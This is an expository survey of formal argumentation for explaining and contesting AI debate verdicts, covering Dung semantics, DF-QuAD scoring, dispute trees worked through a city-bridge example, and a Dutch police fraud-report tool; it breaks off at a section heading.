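# Explaining and contesting debate verdicts reached by formal argumentation

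## Debate verdicts computed from an argument graph

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that settles disputes by calculation. Someone first turns the dispute into an *argument graph*, a set of arguments with links showing which ones attack or support others. A fixed rule, called a *semantics*, then determines from the graph which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is. The *verdict* is the resulting status or strength of the claim under debate. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same graph reaches the same verdict.

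For about three decades, the method was limited in practice by its need for structured input, such as knowledge bases that experts built by hand (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026, *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*). Language models have eased this limit because they can write out the graph from a transcript or from a debate among themselves. This makes formal argumentation a candidate for judging debates with AI in a way that people can check. A language model that only picks a winner gives a name and perhaps some prose, whereas a graph breaks the decision into parts, and a user who distrusts one part can change it and see whether the verdict changes. Whether having such a graph helps people catch more wrong verdicts is much less settled than the mathematics.

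### Attack, defence and acceptance

The mathematics goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), in which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out to formalise the old idea that whoever has the last word wins. His opening example is a quarrel between two people, called I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either, and neither can claim victory. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government. This justifies the refusal to recognise A's government, so A's reply fails and I's original accusation stands again. Researchers call this *reinstatement*, meaning that an attacked argument becomes acceptable because something else defeats its attacker.

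Dung's framework consists only of a set of arguments and a relation recording which attacks which. The wording of the arguments does not matter. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so a person who accepted the whole set could answer every objection using arguments in the set.

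Several semantics follow from these definitions. *Preferred* semantics selects the admissible sets that are not contained in any larger admissible set. *Grounded* semantics is more cautious. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers, then repeatedly adds every argument the current set defends until there are none left to add.

Grounded and preferred semantics can give different results when arguments attack each other in a cycle. In a standard example, one argument is that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and each attacks the other. Preferred semantics yields two sets, each containing one of the arguments. Grounded semantics yields the empty set because neither argument is accepted in the first round. Dung also proved that in a finite graph without cycles, the grounded set is the only preferred set.

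A small debate over a city bridge illustrates the rule. The last column of the table is used only for the numerical semantics discussed later.

| Argument | Link | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| A: The city should replace the bridge now | the claim under debate | 0.5 |
| B: An inspection rated the bridge sound | attacks A | 0.8 |
| C: The inspection skipped the cables | attacks B | 0.9 |
| D: The money is needed for schools | attacks A | 0.6 |
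| E: The money is earmarked for the bridge | attacks D | 0.5 |
| F: Two cables snapped this year | supports A | 0.7 |

Dung's framework represents only attacks, so it leaves out F. Grounded semantics accepts C and E in the first round because nothing attacks them. It accepts A in the second round because C defends it against B and E defends it against D. The third round adds nothing, so the verdict is to accept A. Preferred semantics gives the same verdict because the graph has no loops.

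If a user deletes C's attack on B, perhaps because a different team had inspected the cables separately, B has no attacker and is accepted in the first round. Grounded semantics then rejects A, even though E still defeats D, because one unanswered attack is enough to defeat a claim. C also counts in full as soon as somebody states it, whether it comes from the inspection log or from a rumour.

### Strengths instead of yes or no

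A *quantitative argument graph*, known in the literature as a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), deals with both limitations. It keeps the attacks, adds supports, and gives every argument a *base score*, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how credible the argument is apart from its attackers and supporters. The semantics then computes a *strength* for each argument, also from 0 to 1, that takes its attackers and supporters into account.

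DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) is the rule that appears most often in work with language models. Rago, Toni and colleagues devised it for engineering design in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). Its predecessor, QuAD, produced sudden jumps in strength. In an example about ventilating a dining room, the option of letting users control the ventilation had only supporters and a strength of 0.950. Adding one objection, that careless users waste energy, cut the strength to 0.675 under QuAD and to 0.850 under DF-QuAD. Rago and colleagues thought that QuAD, despite its jumps, might suit some applications and DF-QuAD others.

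DF-QuAD handles each argument in two steps. It first pools the strengths of the attackers, s₁ to sₙ, into one number:

v_a = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

With no attackers, v_a is 0. The supporters give v_s by the same formula. The second step moves the base score v₀ up or down according to the difference:

- if v_a ≥ v_s, strength = v₀ − v₀ × (v_a − v_s)
- if v_s > v_a, strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v_s − v_a)

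When attack outweighs support, an argument loses a share of its base score, and when support outweighs attack, it gains a share of the difference between its base score and 1. In a graph without loops, the calculation starts at the outer arguments, which keep their base scores, and works inwards to the claim.

Nothing attacks or supports C, E and F in the bridge graph, so they stay at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. C reduces B from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and E reduces D from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The pooled attack on A from B and D is 1 − 0.92 × 0.7 = 0.356, and the support from F is 0.7. Support exceeds attack by 0.344, so A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.344 = 0.672.

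Turning a strength into a winner requires a threshold. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used 0.5 in all their experiments, and they report that they neither validated nor tuned it. With that threshold, A wins. Rago, Čyras and Toni showed in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that when the base score is 0.5, both lines of the formula reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (v_s − v_a). A claim that starts at 0.5 therefore ends above the threshold exactly when its pooled support exceeds its pooled attack. When the user removes C's attack on B, B returns to 0.8, the pooled attack on A rises to 0.86, and A falls to 0.42; A's strength also falls under the other semantics.

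### The rule is part of the verdict

Grounded semantics and DF-QuAD do not always agree. Removing F from the original graph changes nothing under grounded semantics, which never used F. Under DF-QuAD, the claim loses its only supporter and its strength drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.356 = 0.322.

| Bridge graph | Grounded semantics (F left out) | DF-QuAD strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| As given | A accepted | 0.672 |
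| Attack of C on B struck out | A rejected | 0.42 |
| F removed | A accepted | 0.322 |

Both columns of the last row have the same arguments and attacks but opposite verdicts. Rago and colleagues presented a result for DF-QuAD that explains why. If there are no supports and every base score is 1, the arguments in the grounded set get strength 1 and all others get 0. Grounded semantics therefore behaves like DF-QuAD with total confidence in every argument. With lower scores, reinstatement is only partial. C at 0.9 leaves B with a strength of 0.08, and E at 0.5 halves D's strength.

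In DF-QuAD, the strength of a claim without supporters can never exceed its base score. Such a claim, if it starts at 0.5, therefore ends below the threshold whenever an attacker keeps any strength, however well the claim's defenders have answered that attacker. Grounded semantics in effect lets a claim stand until somebody defeats it, whereas DF-QuAD with a neutral starting score puts the burden of proof on the proponent, who has to bring positive support. Both are defensible ways to run a debate, but a city council would probably want to know which one it is using.

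Numerical semantics can also give different verdicts on the same graph with the same base scores. The quadratic energy semantics, a common alternative, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a number α. It then moves the base score a fraction α²/(1 + α²) of the way towards 1 if α is positive, or towards 0 if α is negative. On the full bridge graph, F included, this rule lowers the strength of an attacked argument less than DF-QuAD does, leaving B at 0.442 and D at 0.48. A comes out at 0.477, a narrow defeat, whereas DF-QuAD gave it a fairly comfortable win.

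Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, treat such divergence as a defect of the field. In their example, a debate about AI and jobs, a claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two weak supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, quadratic energy 0.37 and a rule based on Euler's number 0.41. For a fourth rule they print 0.62, which would reverse the verdict, but the formula they state for that rule gives about 0.35. With that value, the four scores differ widely but all fall on the same side of the threshold, so the bridge graph is a better illustration of a reversal.

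Their objections to DF-QuAD itself are stronger. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces a claim with no supporters to 0, whatever its base score. If a claim has one attacker and one supporter, both of strength 1, the two cancel out and adding more attackers changes nothing. Scores close to 1 have nearly the same effect. Three attackers at 0.8 have a combined strength of 0.992, so a fourth adds very little. A person who thinks a verdict is wrong may therefore look for a mistake in the arguments when the mistake is in the scoring rule.

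### What a language model does before the calculation

In an AI-judged debate, an AI system decides which side has won. The debaters may be people or language models. The system can read the transcript and answer directly, or it can build an argument graph and apply a semantics, a fixed rule that computes the verdict from the graph. In the second approach, a language model still writes the arguments or extracts them from the transcript, draws the links between them, and in many systems supplies the scores before the system applies the rule.

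*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract arguments from a raw debate text. This involves cutting the text into segments, labelling each as a claim or a premise, checking each pair of arguments for a link, and classing each link as attack or support. The paper's system bases the initial strengths partly on the probabilities the language model assigned to its output words. These probabilities reflect how confident the model was during extraction and are not evidence that an inspection really did skip the cables.

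All these steps are judgements that the semantics cannot check. In the bridge debate, a model has to identify the remark about the cables as a separate argument, link it to the inspection rather than directly to the bridge, and label that link as an attack. If the model had labelled the link from C to B as support, B would have risen to 0.98 and A would have fallen to 0.357, with no error in the calculation.

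Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested how well the combination judges real debates, using 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections, including Oxford-style debates, US Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. In their method, a language model writes arguments from the standpoint of each speaker in the transcript and scores both the arguments and the links. A version of DF-QuAD with weighted links then computes the verdict. The verdict was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% when the same language model answered directly. ArgLLM, an earlier system in which the model generates supporting and attacking arguments without regard to the speakers, was right only about 65% of the time. Computing the verdict from a graph can therefore be much less accurate than asking the model directly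 if the graph fits the debate badly.

In one comparison, they gave a language model the finished graph, with all its scores and weights, and asked it to judge. Its accuracy was 75.1%, more than three percentage points below the formula's on the same material. This is decent evidence for using a formula to decide the verdict.

However, part of the advantage comes from the claim's base score, which the graph does not explain. Han and colleagues took this score from a separate decision model, which read the whole debate and returned a probability for each preset option. That model alone was right 77.0% of the time. When its score was replaced with a neutral 0.5, the graph's accuracy fell to 74.7%, about the same as the language model's direct answer. When the decision model's confidence was 0.8 or higher, running the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33 new ones.

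In a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the verdict depended on two attacks in the argument graph. The claim was that the side in favour had gained more audience support, which was true. The decision model gave this a probability of 0.385. In the graph, two rebuttals weakened two of the arguments against the claim, and the claim reached 0.526, just over the threshold. When Han and colleagues set the weights of those two attacks to zero, it fell to 0.492. A language model had written, attached and weighted the rebuttals, and to check the verdict a reader would have had to find those two attacks among all the other links.

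### Explanation, contestation and oversight

An *explanation* of a verdict is what the system shows a person to account for it, whether the whole graph, part of it, or a text based on it. One form is the dispute tree, in which a proponent answers every attack an opponent can make on the claim. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the calculation of the verdict used. "The city should replace the bridge because two cables snapped" is reasonable but unfaithful under grounded semantics, because the calculation did not use F. Under DF-QuAD, the same sentence includes the argument without which A would have lost.

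Freedman and colleagues hold that a quantitative argument graph is faithful by its nature, just as a decision tree's rules are a faithful account of what the tree computes. This is true of the calculation from scores to verdict, but not of how the language model produced the scores. The graph shows B's score of 0.8, but not why the model assigned 0.8 rather than 0.6. A person can therefore follow every step of the calculation and still not know whether the scores are any good.

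In *contestation*, a person changes an argument, score, link or rule, and the system recomputes the verdict. Several legal and policy texts require or recommend something similar. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the OECD's AI principles, the computing society ACM and the UK's framework for AI regulation all call for ways to challenge or correct automated decisions.

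*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these demands and observes that most AI systems have no technical means of meeting them. It sorts the earlier literature by what people contest, who contests it, and how. People may contest a system's design, its training data, an input, an output or the system as a whole. The challenge may come from the person affected by a decision, a representative, a group acting together, a domain expert or a regulator. The methods range from involving such people in the design to giving them logs and explanations afterwards.

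Leofante and colleagues use a loan application to distinguish three things a person can contest. In their example, a rule grants loans only for continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant can object to the refusal itself, or to how the system reached it, for instance because her break was parental leave. A bank manager or regulator can also object to the definition of continuous employment, without any particular applicant in mind. In the bridge example, these objections correspond to disputing the verdict on A, the attack of C on B, and a general policy such as giving every official inspection a base score of 0.8. A person can reject an outcome without any explanation of it. But to contest the reasoning or the general policy, Leofante and colleagues argue, people need to see inside the system, and a list of influential inputs is often not enough. An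 applicant who learns only that "career breaks" counted against her has a weaker case than one who can see the rule.

From this they conclude that a contestable system must explain itself, exchange reasons with the person who objects, and redress the fault when the objection succeeds, and that the objector must give grounds. They consider the usual explanation methods in machine learning inadequate because these allow no follow-up questions and show none of the steps behind an output. An argument graph can provide all four elements in one format. The explanation is a part of the graph, the grounds are a new argument or attack, the exchange is a dialogue in which the parties add to the graph, and the redress is the recomputed result.

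The case for the format is persuasive, but this is a position paper and contains no experiment in which anyone contested a decision. Leofante and colleagues expect that joining the parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering. The word "needs" in the title also overstates what the argument shows, because the loan example consists of three ordinary if-then rules that an applicant could read and dispute without an argument graph.

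*Oversight*, finally, is a person's ability to detect and correct wrong verdicts without spoiling right ones. Contestation is a means of oversight but does not guarantee it. When a user deletes C's attack on B, the strength of A drops from 0.672 to 0.42 whether or not the inspectors looked at the cables. The deletion corrects a wrong verdict if they did look but spoils a right one if they did not, and the recomputed graph looks the same in both cases.

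Rago and colleagues, who introduced DF-QuAD, noticed an early version of this problem. They proposed letting users work backwards from the result they expected, and in the ventilation example they calculated that an objection would need a base score of 0.05 for the two options to tie. They added that this feature would be undesirable where manipulation could be a concern. In the bridge debate, an opponent of the project could make A lose by arguing F down from 0.7 to anything below 0.356.

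Vasileiou and colleagues favour systems of this kind, but they note that evaluations have yet to establish whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than deciding alone, whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either does separately, and how easily people can find a mistake. Accuracy figures like those of Han and colleagues cannot settle these questions, because nobody in those experiments was looking at the graphs.

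## Dispute trees as explanations of a verdict

One way to explain why a claim won is to replay the debate as a game between a proponent and an opponent. A *dispute tree* is a diagram of their moves. Dung and two co-authors defined it in 2006 as part of a proof procedure, a method for establishing by computer that a claim is acceptable, and it was only later used as an explanation.

When a dispute tree is computed from a finished graph, both players are fictional, and the tree is not a transcript even though it reads like one. Toni (2013), in *A generalised framework for dispute derivations in assumption-based argumentation*, describes procedures in which the two players build a dispute move by move, with the opponent's moves drawn from the stored arguments, not from a person who wants to win. Trees can also come from live exchanges, as in the dialogues between software agents that Fan and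 Toni model in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*.

### Building the tree

Each node of a dispute tree holds one argument and belongs to one of the players. Four rules fix the rest:

- The root is a proponent node holding the claim.
- Every argument that attacks a proponent node's argument appears directly below it, as an opponent node.
- Directly below each opponent node is at most one proponent node, whose argument attacks the opponent's.
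- The tree has no other nodes.

The second and third rules differ because the proponent must answer every objection but needs only one good answer to each. The 2006 definition required exactly one reply to every opponent node. Later versions also allow no reply, so that a tree can show a failed defence.

In the bridge debate, the root is the claim A. Its two attackers, B and D, go below it as opponent nodes. C is the only attack on B and goes below B, and E is the only attack on D and goes below D. Nothing attacks C or E, and the tree is complete:

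- Proponent: A, replace the bridge now
  - Opponent: B, an inspection rated it sound
    - Proponent: C, the inspection skipped the cables
  - Opponent: D, the money is needed for schools
    - Proponent: E, the money is earmarked

F, the snapped cables, is missing because it attacks nothing, so the tree contains no positive reason to replace the bridge.

A tree is *admissible* if every opponent node has a reply and no argument appears on both sides. A set of arguments in the graph is admissible if it is conflict-free and can answer every attack on its members. By the central theorem, the proponent's arguments in an admissible tree always form an admissible set, here {A, C, E}. Conversely, every argument in an admissible set has an admissible tree in which the proponent uses only arguments from that set.

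The first half holds because every attack on a proponent argument is in the tree with a reply below it, so the proponent's arguments defend one another. They also cannot conflict. If one attacked another, the second rule would make the attacker an opponent node too, putting it on both sides.

If a dispute tree is finite and the proponent answers every opponent node, grounded semantics accepts the claim. The last argument on each branch has no attackers, so it is accepted in the first round. Each proponent argument above it is accepted in a later round, because accepted arguments lower in the tree attack all of its attackers.

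### Arguments that attack each other

Suppose the inspection report states that it covered the whole bridge, so that B also attacks C. The branch under B then alternates between C and B forever. The definition allows infinite trees, and this one is admissible because C is always the proponent's and B always the opponent's. A screen could show the loop once and mark it as repeating.

However, B now has an admissible tree too, in which B answers C for ever. A city council would see a complete defence of the project if shown only A's tree, and a complete defence of an argument against it if shown only B's. An infinite admissible tree proves only that a claim can be held consistently, not that it beats its rivals. Grounded semantics accepts neither B nor C in this graph, so it does not accept A either.

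The ban on using an argument for both sides matters in other loops. Suppose the first of three witnesses accuses the second of lying, the second accuses the third, and the third accuses the first. A proponent who defends the first witness must answer the third with the second, and the opponent then answers the second with the first. Every attack has a reply, but the proponent ends up attacking the first witness, whom the tree was meant to defend, so the tree is not admissible.

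### From proof to explanation

An admissible set can contain arguments that are irrelevant to the claim. If someone adds to the bridge graph that the river is popular with anglers, and nothing attacks this remark, then A, C, E and the remark still form an admissible set. To leave such remarks out, Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, define an explanation of a claim as an admissible set that includes the claim and whose members all defend it. One argument *defends* another if it attacks one of the other's attackers, or if a chain of such defences connects the two. Every argument also counts as defending itself.

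Their example is a choice of accommodation in London. The claim is that one should choose a student residence, and the objections are "why not the John Howard Hotel?" and "why not the Ritz?". The John Howard is not quiet, the Ritz is fully booked, and neither is cheap. The first two facts answer one objection each, and the third answers both. The smallest explanation is that neither hotel is cheap. Another explanation is that the John Howard is not quiet and the Ritz is fully booked, and neither fact can be dropped from it. The largest explanation gives all three facts. None of these explanations includes the further argument that London has good public transport.

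Dispute trees produce these explanations. The residence has four admissible trees because there are two possible answers to each of two objections, and the proponent's arguments in any one tree form an explanation. The tree with the fewest distinct proponent arguments gives the smallest explanation. Finding the largest requires merging trees that do not contradict each other.

The definition by sets is a little looser than the trees. Suppose the bridge graph also contained a second reply to B, that the inspector was unqualified, along with the objection that she held a licence and the answer that the licence had expired. The set of A, C, E and the argument about the expired licence would count as an explanation, because that argument defends the charge that she was unqualified, which in turn defends A. But the charge itself is not in the set, so the argument about the expired licence is unnecessary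 there. A tree that answers B with C would leave it out.

The "smallest" explanation can mean the one with the fewest arguments or the one with the fewest assumptions, and Fan and Toni show that these can be different explanations. In a version of their example, one explanation has two arguments and uses two assumptions, while another has three arguments and uses only one. A person looking for weak points might prefer the longer explanation.

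### Why a claim lost

People are most likely to want an explanation when a claim they favoured has lost, but such a claim has no admissible tree. In *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* (2015), Fan and Toni explain a rejection by identifying what would have to be removed for the claim to become acceptable. One version identifies a set of arguments and the other a set of attacks, and neither set may include anything unnecessary.

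If a user deletes C's attack on B from the original bridge graph, A loses. The explanation in terms of arguments is B, and in terms of attacks it is B's attack on A. Both correctly identify the unanswered objection to A. But A lost because C's attack on B is missing, and a method limited to removals cannot restore it. At best, the explanation directs the reader to B, and the reader still has to think of the cables.

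The two versions can require different numbers of removals. Suppose two objections attack a claim and also attack each other. To rescue the claim by removing arguments, both objections must go. Removing just one objection's attack on the claim is also enough, because that objection then defends the claim against the other. In another of their examples, a single argument attacks the replies to two objections. Removing that argument rescues the claim, whereas removing attacks instead means removing two.

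Explaining a loss reliably is also harder. One finished tree is enough to prove that a claim is acceptable, but when a tree fails, a different reply might still have succeeded. Fan and Toni describe a claim with one attacker and two possible replies. Two arguments attack the first reply, but only one of them attacks the second. The tree with the first reply suggests that both arguments must be removed to make the claim acceptable, while the tree with the second shows that removing the one they share is enough. The system must build every tree to be sure of finding the smallest explanation. Fan and Toni suggest settling for a single tree when building them all takes too much computation.

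When grounded semantics accepts an attacker of the claim, that attacker's dispute tree also shows why the claim is rejected. If C's attack on B is deleted, B has no attackers and its tree is a single node. That node proves that B is accepted and, since B attacks A, that A is rejected. This proof is not available when B and C attack each other. In that case A has an admissible tree, so Fan and Toni's method would not treat A as rejected, although grounded semantics does not accept it.

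### What a person can check

The theorems about dispute trees guarantee, relative to the graph, that every acceptable claim has a tree, that an admissible tree never defends an unacceptable claim, and that everything in the tree bears on the claim.

The last of them is the most useful in practice, because a tree narrows down where a mistake could matter. If B or D is false, or its attack is a misreading, A still wins. To overturn the verdict under grounded semantics, a reader has to find a fault on the proponent's side: C or E is untrue, C does not answer B, E does not answer D, or the graph is missing an unanswered objection to A, C or E. A council member could check this short list against the inspection log.

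The log is necessary because the tree cannot supply the answers. Suppose inspectors came back in May and tested the cables, but no debater mentioned it, or the language model that built the graph left it out. C then has no attacker, and the tree looks the same as if the cables had never been tested. Dung and Thang find in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures* that the soundness of a dispute depends on the opponent's moves and its completeness on the proponent's. In a debate, a bad claim can have a flawless proof because nobody recorded an objection, and a good claim can lose for lack of a reply.

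A wrongly drawn link is easier to catch, since the tree places the two arguments next to each other. If C is about an inspection in 2019 and B is about one in 2024, a careful reader may notice that C does not answer B. But nothing in the tree marks the error, and a reader who looks only at its shape will see an objection with a reply beneath it.

Every acceptable claim is guaranteed to have a dispute tree, whether or not the graph describes the world correctly, so a checker can't treat a complete and orderly tree as evidence that the verdict is right.

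Some errors are inside the arguments. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) criticises abstract dispute trees for omitting the internal structure of arguments, which leaves the reader unable to follow each inference. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) gives a medical example that shows how much this can matter. An eye doctor plans laser surgery for Peter, a short-sighted student, and is surprised when a decision support system recommends implanting lenses instead. According to the system's rules, students are short of money unless they have rich parents, and patients who are short of money do not get laser surgery.

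Schulz and Toni's *attack trees* are related to dispute trees, but each node is itself a small tree of rules, facts and assumptions. Where an abstract tree might contain only the node "Peter cannot afford it", an attack tree lets the doctor see that the system assumed Peter's parents were not rich because nobody had entered that they were. If they are rich, adding that fact makes laser surgery one of the program's possible solutions. Explanation by tree works best in cases like this, where the missing information appears as an assumption and the reader knows the assumption is false.

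Fan and Toni did not test their explanations on people in either of their 2015 papers, though they list such experiments as future work in the one on rejected claims. The results might not be good. In *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017) say they think people need significant training to use argument diagrams effectively, and they propose generating ordinary prose instead.

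### How trees grow, and what shortening them costs

The bridge tree has five nodes for five arguments. In larger debates, a tree can be far bigger than its graph because an argument appears again on every branch that uses it. For example, if a claim has two attackers and a single reply defeats both, the reply appears twice in the tree. If that reply also has two attackers that share a single reply, the second reply appears four times. After ten such rounds, the graph has 31 arguments and the tree has 4,093 nodes. *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* does not cover tree-based games in detail because of this exponential growth.

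The number of possible trees also grows quickly. Ten objections with three independent replies each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, trees for the same claim. A system that displays one tree hides the other defences, and two people who ask about the same verdict may get different explanations. Showing only one tree also makes an accepted claim look more fragile than it is, because a reader who refutes the displayed reply may think the verdict has been overturned when two other replies still support it.

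One remedy is to start with a smaller graph. *Justifying Argument Acceptance with Collective Attacks* lets several arguments attack jointly, so representing a set of rules takes fewer arguments and the trees are more concise. Another is to show only the arguments that matter most, for instance those necessary or sufficient for the verdict, as Borg and Bex (2020) do in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*.

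Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, offer readers a choice between a full and a shorter explanation of a decision. Their system picks options that meet a user's goals. In one example, the user wants accommodation that is both cheap and near. The full explanation for choosing the student residence is a dispute tree. The proponent recommends the residence, the opponent objects that it fails if it is not cheap, and the proponent replies that it is cheap. The same exchange follows about being near. The *lean explanation* is just "cheap, near". The John Howard Hotel is near but expensive, so the lean explanation for rejecting it is "cheap", the goal it does not meet.

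A lean explanation is thus a list taken from the ends of the branches rather than a smaller tree. When several trees are available, Fan and Toni give rules for choosing one. For a successful option, they choose a tree whose final arguments rest on as few assumptions as possible. For a failed one, they choose a *best-effort* tree, in which the proponent leaves an objection unanswered only if nothing in the graph attacks it, and no other choice of replies would answer one of these objections without leaving a new one unanswered. The reader still has to trust the system that no other tree would have succeeded.

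Fan and Toni prove that every option has a lean explanation, and that under most of their criteria it is unique, so people who ask twice get the same answer. They intend it for users who do not need to know how the system chose, and accept that it leaves out the decision criterion. A lean explanation of a debate would also leave out the objections. The branches of the bridge tree end in C and E, so the explanation would read "the inspection skipped the cables, and the money is earmarked", which sounds like a positive case for a new bridge. Without B and D, the reader cannot tell that both statements are only replies to objections.

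### Trees for graphs with numbers

A tree of attacks and replies cannot explain the result in a quantitative argument graph, where supporting arguments also affect a claim's strength. Čyras, Kampik and Weng's 2022 workshop paper, *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, instead proposed a *quantitative dispute tree* to explain why a claim's strength ended above or below its base score. The tree assigns an argument to the proponent if it raises the claim's strength and to the opponent if it lowers it.

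This requires a measure of contribution, and they list four. The simplest is to remove an argument, recompute the claim's strength and take the difference. The others remove an argument after first cutting off its own attackers and supporters, average its effect over all possible subsets of the other arguments, or calculate how sensitive the claim is to a small change in the argument's base score. Applied to the bridge graph under DF-QuAD, where A has a strength of 0.672, the simplest measure gives these results:

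| Argument removed | Strength of A without it | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|
| F: two cables snapped | 0.322 | +0.350 |
| C: inspection skipped the cables | 0.420 | +0.252 |
| E: money is earmarked | 0.534 | +0.138 |
| B: inspection rated the bridge sound | 0.700 | −0.028 |
| D: money is needed for schools | 0.810 | −0.138 |

F turns out to be A's most important support, even though it is absent from the ordinary dispute tree. But the measures have weaknesses. Čyras and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts only the strongest attacker. Removing one of two equally strong attackers then changes nothing, so both get a contribution of zero even though together they weaken the claim. They called their work "a very preliminary step", and two of them later contributed to a broader comparison of such measures, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues' *Contribution functions for quantitative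 bipolar argumentation graphs*.

A quantitative tree need not include every attacker, only enough of the graph to establish that the claim ends above (or below) its base score however many of the remaining arguments are added back. In the workshop paper's example, a claim rises from 0.5 to 0.519, and a tree with one supporter, one attacker and an argument against that attacker is sufficient. The margin can be tiny, since adding one more argument from the graph to those three lowers the claim's score from 0.524 to 0.5003.

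By the same test, A, B, C and F are sufficient for the bridge. With only these four, A has a strength of 0.81. Adding D lowers it to 0.534, and then adding E raises it to the final 0.672, so A never falls below its base score of 0.5. The tree can therefore omit the schools and the earmarked money, which the ordinary dispute tree could not do.

But D is the stronger objection in the final calculation, with a strength of 0.3 against 0.08 for B. The shortened tree leaves out D, even though it lowers A's strength the most, and keeps B, which has little effect, because B connects C to the claim. Leaving out D is safe only if its base score of 0.6 is about right. If that score should have been 0.7 and the money turns out not to be earmarked, A falls to 0.488 and loses. A council member who had seen only the short tree would not have known to ask about the score or the earmarking.

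## Minimal explanations and the Dutch police fraud-report system

The Dutch police use formal argumentation to decide whether a citizen's report of online trade fraud is likely to describe a crime. They receive about 60,000 such reports a year, about problems such as fake web shops or sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. Some turn out to be honest mistakes, such as a shop sending the wrong product. The police used to check every report by hand. *AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024) describes the tool that took over this first check. It recommends filing an official report only if the case may be fraud, but citizens can file one either way.

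### From complaint to recommendation

The citizen fills in a form with a free-text box for telling the story, and the tool picks out basic facts from it. Bex and his colleagues tried machine learning for this step, but the version in use relies mainly on regular expressions, which are fixed search patterns for words and phrases. The tool then applies rules based on Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code and on police policy. These rules are *defeasible*, meaning each holds unless an exception applies. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), the tool has 43 rules, seven conclusions to settle and 30 facts it can ask about.

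In Bex's simplified version, a case is presumably fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product, and the seller used deception. A false location or a false website counts as deception. The tool infers that the seller did not send the product if nothing arrived and the buyer has waited long enough, unless there was a delivery failure.

Bex (2023), in *The National Police Lab AI*, gives a fictitious example. A buyer finds a bicycle on eBay, and the seller says he lives far away and will send it. The buyer pays, receives nothing, and then sees on Facebook that the seller lives nearby. The tool extracts three facts: the buyer paid, the bicycle was not delivered, and the seller gave a false location. It need not ask about a false website, because the false location already establishes deception. It need not ask about a delivery failure yet either, because that exception would defeat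 an argument that the seller kept the bicycle, and the tool does not have that argument. The only useful question is whether the buyer waited. If he did, a delivery failure could change the result, so it becomes worth asking about. The tool stops asking questions when all seven conclusions are *stable*, meaning that no further answer could change them.

If the buyer did not wait, the sample reply states that "it is not a case of fraud" because he did not wait at least five days, and recommends not filing a report for now. The reason is faithful to the calculation, in which waiting was the missing condition. But the verdict is worded too strongly, because the calculation shows only that fraud cannot be concluded yet, not that the seller is honest. On the third day, the victim of a real fraud would get the same reply as a buyer whose parcel is in the post.

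In the police's own evaluation, the tool agreed with case workers about 90% of the time on whether to file a report, though an error that case workers also make counts as agreement. The reporting process took about 15 minutes per complaint instead of two hours.

### Explaining acceptance and non-acceptance

A complex rule-based system allows many different explanations of the same result, as Bex notes, even though people often assume that rule-based systems explain themselves. Borg and Bex developed a framework for choosing among these explanations and applied it to the police's tools in *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police* (2021). The framework's explanations are sets of arguments, without the order of objections and replies that a dispute tree has.

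An *acceptance explanation* consists of the accepted arguments that defend the claim, directly or indirectly. For the bridge claim A, these are C (the inspection skipped the cables) and E (the money is earmarked). When preferred semantics gives several accepted sets, Borg and Bex explain why a claim belongs to at least one of them by taking its defenders from a single set that contains it. To explain why it belongs to all of them, they combine its defenders from every set.

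A *non-acceptance explanation* consists of the claim's direct and indirect attackers that the accepted set does not attack. If C does not attack B, the explanation for A's defeat is B, as it was under Fan and Toni's method. The explanation leaves out D because E still attacks D. Under grounded semantics, the explanation is also B when B and C attack each other, a case that Fan and Toni's method does not cover.

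The buyer who has not waited needs a different kind of explanation. There is no argument that the seller kept the bicycle, so there is no complete argument for fraud and there are no attackers to list. The explanation has to refer to the rules and name the missing condition. In Bex's explanation, the tool does not accept the conclusion because the observation "waited" is missing. The tool can identify this omission because the rules specify in advance what a fraud case needs. The bridge debate has no such list, so if nobody mentions the cables, software cannot identify them as missing.

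### Necessary and sufficient arguments

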